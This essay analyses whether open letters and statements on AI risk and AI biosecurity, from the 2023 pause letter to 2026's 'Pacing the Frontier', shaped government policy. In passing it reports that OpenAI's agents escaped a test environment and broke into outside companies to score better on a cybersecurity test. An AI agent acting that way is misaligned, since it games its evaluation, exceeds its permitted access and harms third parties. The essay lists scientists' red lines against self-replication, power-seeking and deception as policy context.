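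The letters are more likely to have influenced the summit on AI safety. Sunak announced it on 7 June, eight days after CAIS released its one-sentence statement, and no public plan for the summit predates the letters. In October he quoted the statement in a speech setting out his aims for the summit, though he added that people needn't lose sleep over the risk right now. Von der Leyen had quoted it in September, just before she proposed an international AI panel modelled on the one for climate.

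These quotations show that the sentence reached the people who set the agenda and that they found it useful, but not that Sunak would have dropped the summit without it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians and scientists at about the same time, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a new industry. The sentence probably made it easier for him to discuss extinction without sounding eccentric, as its organisers had hoped it would for researchers.

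At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they left out "extinction", the most distinctive word in the CAIS sentence, and accepted no legal obligations. China and the United States both signed, but perhaps neither would have if the declaration had been legally binding.

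Britain also turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, some of them before release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. This testing changed practice inside the companies. The pause letter had called for public funding of safety research, and the institute provided a small part of what it called for. But the taskforce is older than both letters.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it also dealt with DNA synthesis screening. The letters may have contributed to the order, but so did many other things. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

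No pause followed. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, announced a new AI company in July.

### Chinese and Western scientists on red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring scientists from China and the West together in private, as the Pugwash conferences did with Soviet and American scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the dialogues with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first took place in England in October 2023.

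The participants agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. They said AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their ability to do any of these things. The weapons line covers any system that would substantially increase someone's ability to design such weapons or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.

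Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul and listed some of the same dangers, including deception, autonomous replication and help with chemical and biological weapons. China took part but did not sign. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

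The overlap suggests some influence, but it is not much stronger evidence than the timing. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had arranged tests of whether it could replicate itself, and British officials had written about most of these dangers before Bletchley. The ministers and the scientists were probably drawing on the same earlier work. The dialogues did produce an agreement between prominent Chinese and Western scientists that officials on either side could use.

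Several of the same people also made their case in a scientific journal. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published their demands in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese universities. A journal article gives its authors room to argue for a long list of measures, at the price of having far fewer names than an open letter:

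- Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Regulators should make developers report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and give outside auditors access to models from the start of development.
- Developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do.
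- Governments should prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary.

Bengio and colleagues also wanted rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches specified capabilities. This is a clever way to handle disagreement about how fast AI will advance, because a sceptic who expects slow progress can accept a strict rule he thinks will never apply. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to promise specific safety measures if their models turned out to have specific dangerous capabilities.

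Sixteen companies made roughly this kind of promise in Seoul, but Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, a month before the article first circulated as a draft. The demand for a third of research budgets is easier to trace because the figure is specific, and no major government or company has adopted it.

In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires large developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said he had drawn on a report that the governor had commissioned from experts. The article may have influenced those experts, but their report influenced the law more directly.

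### Two appeals in 2025

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on what AI must never do, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the call at the UN General Assembly with the support of more than 200 prominent people. The text gave examples of possible red lines but left the choice to governments.

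Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He was restating existing policy, so he may not have been responding to the call. He took the same position at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

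The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a shorter and more radical statement in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. Like the 2015 statement on gene editing, the FLI statement gave nobody the job of deciding when a consensus existed.

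Eleven months later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would create a new federal department, pause advanced AI development until the department has staff and rules, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for some offences, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate and House versions are both still in committee.

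FLI's statement may have helped make a ban acceptable to propose, but little in the bill appears to come from it. Sanders wants a permanent ban, whereas the signatories specified conditions for lifting theirs. The bill's definition of advanced AI starts at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a threshold that was already in the EU's AI Act but is not in FLI's statement. The sponsors also introduced the bill after a summer of alarming incidents, which would have given them a reason to act even without the statement.

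### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

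The signatories made a modest request. They wanted governments to have the means to slow AI down, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that these were to be used only if necessary. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

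The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, calls it the most important open letter in years.

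Few people from these companies had signed the 2023 pause letter. The new letter asked for much less, so the difference doesn't prove that opinion inside the companies had changed. But its signatories included people who would have to carry out a slowdown, and who knew better than outsiders how much AI research their systems were already doing.

The letter's title soon became a political phrase, which is good evidence that the letter got attention. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote in a letter that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei called his essay of 12 September "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him.

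President Trump refused to slow AI development. Two days after the essay, he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On social media he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to his belief that AI leadership is central to the competition with China. If so, more signatories would not have persuaded him, because the letter did not dispute that belief. An agreement that also slowed China down might have persuaded him.

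### The letter, the hacking incidents and the September agreements

Fifteen days after refusing, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with the heads of six technology companies. Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) presents the accord as the result of a chain of events in which AI agents hacked outside companies, employees responded with the letter, Amodei followed with his essay, and Trump then brought the company heads to the White House. The events happened in that order, but the hacks could have led to the accord without the letter.

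On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own through software, had escaped a test environment. They had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said the industry might have to slow down.

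Some officials had wanted stronger oversight for months before the letter appeared. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, traces their alarm to the spring, when they realised that Anthropic's Mythos model could be used for cyberattacks. A senior official called it a "red flashing light". In May, Trump dropped a planned order on reviewing new models, then signed a weaker version. By late June the government had blocked access to Mythos and partly restored it (Zimmermann (2026), in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The letter therefore can't have put AI safety on the White House agenda, because it was already there. The signatories themselves referred to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases".

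The same investigation reports that the July hack increased officials' fear of uncontrolled models. It mentions the September calls for a slowdown but not the employees' letter. This omission is weak evidence that the letter had no effect, since journalists don't report every influence, and officials may prefer to say they were influenced by a hack rather than a petition. Official papers might help settle the question, but the administration has not released even its framework for reviewing new models, as advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

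The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

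The promise about hacking closely matches the incidents, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it with the companies' own disclosures. The employees had asked for help in slowing down AI development and for the involvement of other countries, but the accord provides neither. It is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the safeguards.

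The promise of outside evaluators is the part of the accord most likely to have been influenced by the chain of events that Townhall describes. Amodei's essay had called for evaluators inside the companies, and he signed the accord. But outside auditing was an old idea, and Bengio and colleagues had asked for a stronger version in 2024, with access required by law. Townhall says the accord places evaluators inside the companies, but the accord requires only that companies work with an outside evaluator.

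The incidents most likely gave the White House a reason to want an agreement, and the company heads' public appeal probably affected the agreement's timing and content. The employees' letter may have encouraged the company heads, especially Altman, whose chief scientist had signed it. Amodei had signed it himself, so it is unlikely to have changed his views.

The case that the letter influenced the US–China agreement is no stronger. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The dialogue is at least international, as the employees had wanted, and officials could one day use it to discuss pacing. But neither government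 mentioned developing tools for that purpose.

Other events could also have led to the agreement. The two governments had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations before the visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Governments would also have an obvious reason to want a channel for reporting incidents after agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies, even without an open letter.

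### Since October

Support for a slowdown has remained limited in Washington. On 8 October, Representatives Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said that slowing AI development was not an option (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*). They preferred a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down a dangerous system. This differs from the employees' request because shutting down one system doesn't affect how fast companies build the next.

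Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives the word as "globalist". Opposing "globalist" regulation would leave more room for American rules.

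He also met Xi again on that trip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement extends a principle that Biden and Xi had accepted for nuclear weapons in November 2024, so the recent letters are unlikely to be its source.

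A more promising sign that "Pacing the Frontier" influenced policy comes from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such systems were the letter's main subject, and the addition came after the letter. But Trahan could also have taken the idea from Amodei's essay or from the companies' own reports on automating research. An earlier draft of the bill or an explanation from her staff would help show where the idea came from.

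Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so her proposal may have a better chance. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, and Trump could veto it.

| Statement | Main request | Level reached | Possible further influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause | Attention | Agenda: the call for a global summit |
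| CAIS sentence, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Agenda, probably | Wording of the Bletchley Declaration |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Five limits on AI systems | Unclear | Wording of the Seoul ministers' statement |
| *Science* article, May 2024 | More safety research; mandatory safeguards | Unclear | California's law, through a commissioned report |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Attention | None visible |
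| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional ban | Attention | Agenda: bills in Congress |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | International effort on tools for pacing AI | Attention | Wording of the FRONTIER Act draft |

### Company interests and present harms

Some of Trump's advisers think the calls for a slowdown serve the companies making them. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" (ANI's *If they can't do it, step aside*). He accused them of wanting to suspend competition law so they could form a cartel. Vice President Vance said companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

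The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that applies to everyone would protect the leading companies from competitors catching up, and large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Employees who own shares in the leading companies would benefit too. But the opponents also have interests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk helped stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sacks's firm has large investments in AI.

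Company interests explain some of the letters better than others. The 2024 article, written mostly by people at universities, proposed licensing and legal liability, which would be expensive for the leading companies. Company interests better explain which requests succeed. The companies accepted an accord that lets them choose their own auditors, and nobody has made them accept anything as costly as the article's proposals.

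Other critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, told Sunak that he was neglecting people already affected by AI at work and elsewhere. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that warnings about extinction distract the public from these harms.

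Governments' later actions give the critics some support. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American government's hostility to such work may explain this better than the letters do, since the letters were nearly two years old by then. Other governments have continued to address present harms. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans practices such as social scoring. The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 dealt with children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property and censorship, and AP's summary mentions no risk of losing control of AI.

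## What have statements on AI and biosecurity asked for, and what came of them?

Five texts on AI and biosecurity published since 2024 led to more meetings, an access framework and a working group, but no binding rule clearly traces back to any of them. Most of their requests were for voluntary action, and none had a deadline. The clearest follow-up came from the organisations that made the requests, so it is hard to tell whether publishing them persuaded anyone else.

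### Ten promises by protein designers

The protein designers' pledge of March 2024 grew out of an AI safety summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* explains that commitments could set standards for the whole field, for example by obliging scientists to report worrying research. President Biden signed his executive order on AI days after the summit, so scientists and officials were working on rules at the same time. According to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024), the organisers released the pledge at a biomolecular engineering conference in Boston.

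*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten commitments. The most specific is to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. Signatories also promise to help improve screening, to evaluate their own software for risks, to review those risks at regular secure meetings and to report concerning research. Each commitment comes with suggestions, such as making screening a condition of publication, but signatories choose which suggestions to follow.

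*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a news commentary, called the commitments "relatively short on concrete actions". That criticism is fair for most of the ten commitments but less so for the promise about DNA, which an auditor could check against a laboratory's orders. However, the pledge has no auditor or reporting requirement, and laboratories don't normally publish their orders, so there is no public measure of how many signatories have kept the promise.

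Even if every signatory complied, that would be weak evidence that the statement had influenced them. Most of the large DNA suppliers already belonged to the consortium that screens orders, so a protein designer could keep her promise without changing where she bought DNA. Better evidence would be laboratories that switched suppliers after March 2024, or journals that started asking authors where they had bought their DNA.

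There is more evidence of action on the promises to keep meeting and to improve screening. Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develop protein-design software, held a roundtable and a workshop in 2024 and surveyed its members, then used the results to answer a government request for information on biological AI models. In January 2025 another workshop built on the pledge by recommending actions, including better screening for AI-designed sequences (*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*). Two signatories at Microsoft, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, published a study with colleagues in October 2025 that found gaps in screening software and reported on repairs. This is the kind of work the pledge describes, but they had begun it in 2023, before the pledge existed.

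The emphasis on DNA also made the pledge acceptable to people who oppose rules for AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, signed as a supporter. DailyAI quotes him as saying governments should control the machines that synthesise proteins, "not the AI research itself".

### NTI's forum and the requests around it

In its 2024 statement, the Global Health Security Agenda's biosafety group repeated an earlier call for countries to write standard guidance on screening, and encouraged DNA suppliers abroad to follow the American health department's guidance so that they could sell to federally funded researchers. The group also endorsed six recommendations from an NTI report, including one to establish an international forum on AI and biology.

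That forum now exists. NTI held its first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with more than 25 participants, including people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. NTI would probably have set up the forum without the biosafety group's support, since it had already recommended the forum in its own report, and it credits that report in its account of the meeting. The group's support may have helped NTI recruit participants.

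In July 2025 the forum, by then called the AIxBio Global Forum, produced the statement that NTI presented in Geneva. Its signatories include Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, an Anthropic employee and a Twist Bioscience executive. The signed text gives none of its audiences a task of its own. NTI divided up the work in its separate announcement:

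- Governments and private funders should pay for research on guardrails for biological AI tools.
- Funders of life science should reward responsible development and consider biosecurity when they award grants.
- Governments should promote good safeguards through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives, once people know which safeguards work.

None of these recommendations is addressed to AI companies, although the announcement's introduction calls on industry to act. The omission is odd because companies can act sooner than governments and had staff in the forum.

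The Bio Funders Compact, whose members agree to consider biosecurity in their funding decisions, resembles what the statement asks of funders but predates it by more than a year. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) dates the launch to June 2024. NTI launched the compact with CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and two other funders. Staff of CEPI and of Sentinel Bio, another founding member, later signed the statement, so they were recommending something their own organisations already did. To show that the statement influenced funders, we would need a funder that changed its grant conditions after July 2025 and cited the statement as a reason. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page lists no such case among the forum's results.

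The forum's work has become more specific since the statement. One of its working groups discussed how to control access to biological design tools, and in January 2026 NTI published a framework for doing so. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises the framework's main principle as tiering access according to a tool's risk. Sarah Carter, one of the framework's two authors, had signed the statement. The framework is a reasonable way to turn "technical guardrails" into something a developer can use, but developers still have to adopt it.

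### Recommendations from a dialogue with China

The Geneva-based organisation INHR and the think tank CNAS run a trilateral dialogue that is mainly about military AI. Its participants include retired generals, diplomats and technical specialists from China, the United States and 11 other countries. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, whose members met in 2025 around events in Geneva and Shanghai.

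The resulting text, INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, makes 20 recommendations. Participants in the working group acted in a personal capacity, and the text does not necessarily reflect the views of all of them. Fifteen organisations endorsed it, including centres at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins. CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS never takes institutional positions and so did not endorse it. These arrangements make it easier for Chinese and American specialists to discuss a sensitive subject with each other, but officials cannot tell which participants accepted which recommendation.

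The recommendations are detailed but cautious. They include screening policies that cover DNA suppliers, their customers and manufacturers of desktop synthesis machines. Under the recommendations, each government would be able to test advanced models for dangerous biological capabilities, and would name one agency as its contact point for other governments. Another suggestion is that investors could make biosecurity training a condition of funding for AI start-ups. But many of the 20 recommendations are only for governments to "consider" or "explore" something, so a government could consider a measure, reject it and still have followed the recommendation.

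No government has publicly said that the recommendations led it to adopt a policy. Some overlap with earlier proposals. For instance, one recommendation is for a mechanism to give scientific advice to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, but those members had already proposed such a mechanism in 2022. If governments create it, the dialogue will deserve at most a small share of the credit.

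### Why some developers leave out viruses

The developers of two leading biological AI tools limited the viral data used to train their models. EvolutionaryScale withheld certain viral sequences from the training data for ESM3, which designs proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms. They wanted to prevent anyone from using Evo to develop biological weapons, according to Iraola Iribarren in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*.

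Several of these developers had signed the protein designers' pledge, including Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu of the Evo team and Alexander Rives of the ESM3 team. The exclusions are consistent with the pledge, which calls on signatories to reduce meaningful risks before releasing software. But the pledge probably did not cause the Evo team's decision. The first version of Evo came out in late February 2024, about ten days before the pledge, and the team had already excluded the same group of viruses. The discussions that began at the 2023 summit could still have influenced the team.

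Excluding data seems to reduce a model's abilities with viruses, at least at first. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on virus-related tests when data was excluded. But some of the same researchers found that further training on viral data restored part of Evo 2's ability. So a developer who leaves data out of an open model can't stop someone else from training the model on it later, if the data is available.

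### Five levels for biological data

In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed restricting access to the data itself. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, made the case in *Science*, and a companion paper gives the details. They want nearly all biological data to remain open, and propose controls only for new data about pathogens that could give AI systems dangerous abilities. They sort data into five levels:

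| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | None required |
| 1 | General features of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
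| 4 | Changes that would make possible pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening beforehand, with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Medical researchers already use this method with health records in England, but nobody has yet used it to train large AI models. Such an environment would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories can use.

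They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The board would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed date and could appeal them. The group deliberately departs from the arrangement after Asilomar, in which the NIH both funded and regulated research, but would accept initial rules from the NIH if Congress is slow.

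Some news reports overstated support for the proposal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. They had actually endorsed one of the entreaties from the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting, which called in general terms for a system of data access control. Only four of the *Science* article's 12 authors had joined that entreaty, and nobody knows how many of its endorsers would accept the framework's five levels. The entreaty did lead to a more detailed proposal within a year, which is more than most statements achieve.

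### Would the controls slow down science?

Biologists have shared data openly for decades because they can't predict who will find a use for it. An epidemic is the strongest test of any restriction, because delay leads to deaths. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blogger who otherwise admires the proposal asks how its access levels would have worked in early 2020.

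Bloomfield and colleagues reply that governments should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers part of the objection, but somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, but the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. An exemption that depended on the declaration would have come almost three weeks after the genome was published.

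The exemption also might not cover research done before an outbreak. Vaccine designers moved quickly in 2020 partly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. If similar work falls under level 3 in future, the delay will occur long before anyone notices an epidemic and will be hard to measure. Guaranteed decision dates would help if the board had enough staff to meet them.

A better argument from Bloomfield and colleagues is that restricting data could help keep models open. If outsiders can't easily get the data needed to give a model dangerous abilities, its developer has less reason to keep the model secret. This should appeal to scientists who care more about sharing software than about unrestricted access to a small amount of data. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that rules made calmly now would do less damage than rules made in a hurry after a disaster.

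The levels are less certain to work. They would apply only to new data, so anyone could still use what is already public. They also assume that a model needs experimental results, not just genetic sequences, to learn how a virus behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict aspects of a virus's behavior from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the board might have to restrict far more data, which would make the open-science objection much stronger.

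No government appears to have adopted the levels. Two of the people behind them, Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, also co-wrote, with many others, the paper describing Evo 2, which came out a year before the proposal. Their work on Evo 2 may have affected a developer's practice more than the article has so far.

### Where the five texts agree

| Text | Addressee | Specific action | Deadline | Means of enforcement | Follow-up |
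|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers' pledge, 2024 | The signatories | Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen | None | None | Workshops and recommended actions |
| Global Health Security Agenda group, 2024 | Governments, industry, scientists, civil society | Write national guidance on screening; establish an AI and biology forum | None | None | NTI's forum, which NTI had already recommended |
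| AIxBio Global Forum, 2025 | Governments, industry, academia, philanthropy, civil society | None in the signed text | None | None; NTI separately suggests regulations | NTI's access framework; working group on evaluations |
| INHR/CNAS recommendations | Governments | Screen DNA orders and customers; test advanced models | None | Governments to consider mandates | None visible |
| Data levels, 2026 | Governments, funders and others | Restrict access to some new pathogen data | None | Independent board, or funding conditions until it exists | None visible |

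Screening has the broadest support in these texts. The protein designers, the biosafety group and the INHR/CNAS dialogue all support it, and the forum's statement mentions evasion of screening as a danger. Screening has the advantage of working the same way whether a harmful design came from an AI system or a textbook. But AI researchers may find it easy to agree on, as with the June 2026 letter, because DNA suppliers would do most of the screening work.

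Testing models before release is nearly as common a request, though the statements differ on who should do it. The protein designers promise to test their own software, while the dialogue's participants also want governments to be able to test models. Developers know their models better than officials do, but they also have more to lose if a model fails the test.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because many of the same people backed more than one of the texts. For example, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, supported the protein designers' pledge, signed the forum's statement and co-wrote the *Science* article, and his centre endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations. At least five of the 15 organisations that endorsed those recommendations had staff who signed the forum's statement. The five texts therefore come from one overlapping network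 rather than five independent groups. Their agreement still has some value because the network includes Chinese and American institutions.

The texts differ on openness. The protein designers presume that scientists should share their software, and warn against overstating risks as an excuse for limiting open science. They accept limits only when a developer has identified a serious risk and can't resolve it. The dialogue asks governments to consider when it might be appropriate to regulate open models, including by limiting access to code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The proposal for data levels would restrict data partly to avoid restricting models. A scientist could consistently support both this proposal and the pledge, but she would have to accept that a board outside her field could decide who sees her results.

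### Did the statements lead to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab?

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million between them, mostly as computing and free use of their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company whose co-founder Glen Gowers had signed the protein designers' pledge, will also take part.

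The lab will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Hindustan Times adds that the lab will make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's description does not list this among the lab's first tasks. The early work therefore resembles the parts of the statements about using AI for defence. The protein designers promised to help with outbreaks, and the biosafety group endorsed using AI to prepare for pandemics. The plans contain much less about guardrails and model testing, which the statements emphasised more.

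The government's text cites none of the five statements. It presents the lab as part of Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which predates all of them. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes the strategy's aim of making the country resilient to biological risks by 2030. Two specialists at British organisations, Cassidy Nelson and Nicole Wheeler, signed the forum's statement, and they or others may have advised officials. But no public evidence shows that they did so on this project, or that the statement changed the project's design.

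Companies had a more obvious part in it. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, Anthropic's head of international affairs and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, and describes the lab as part of Britain's effort to stay relevant in AI while lagging behind the United States and China. The companies' contribution is generous, but it also gives them a role in a national institution, and it costs them less than the same amount in cash because they set the price of using their own models.

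### How much does AI help a novice?

The forum warned that AI lowers barriers to causing harm. The evidence for this depends heavily on whether researchers test what people can do at a computer or what they can do in a laboratory.

In early 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave people only marginal help with information about biological threats, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of the protein designers' pledge. Later models did much better on computer tasks. In a February 2026 study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, novices answered difficult biology questions with either AI systems or the internet alone. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and on three of four tests they outperformed experts who had only the internet.

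Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks that resembled stages of work with viruses. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI systems.

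Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to measure AI's effect on completion precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate or cut it sharply without the trial detecting it.

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but the novices who used it did not become competent virologists over one summer.

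This result is a good reason to distrust claims that anyone with a chatbot could make a biological weapon by the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have changed. In August, Anthropic said that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in appearing careful, so its claim can't replace a trial, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Evidence lagged behind the models in 2025 too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that a participant at a June 2025 meeting of experts complained that research influencing policy that year had come out in 2024 and tested models built in 2022.

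The trial also provides almost no evidence on the other main warning, that AI could help skilled people design something worse than nature has produced. The data levels and much of the protein designers' pledge are about that danger, so someone could consistently support both while believing that chatbots give novices little practical help.

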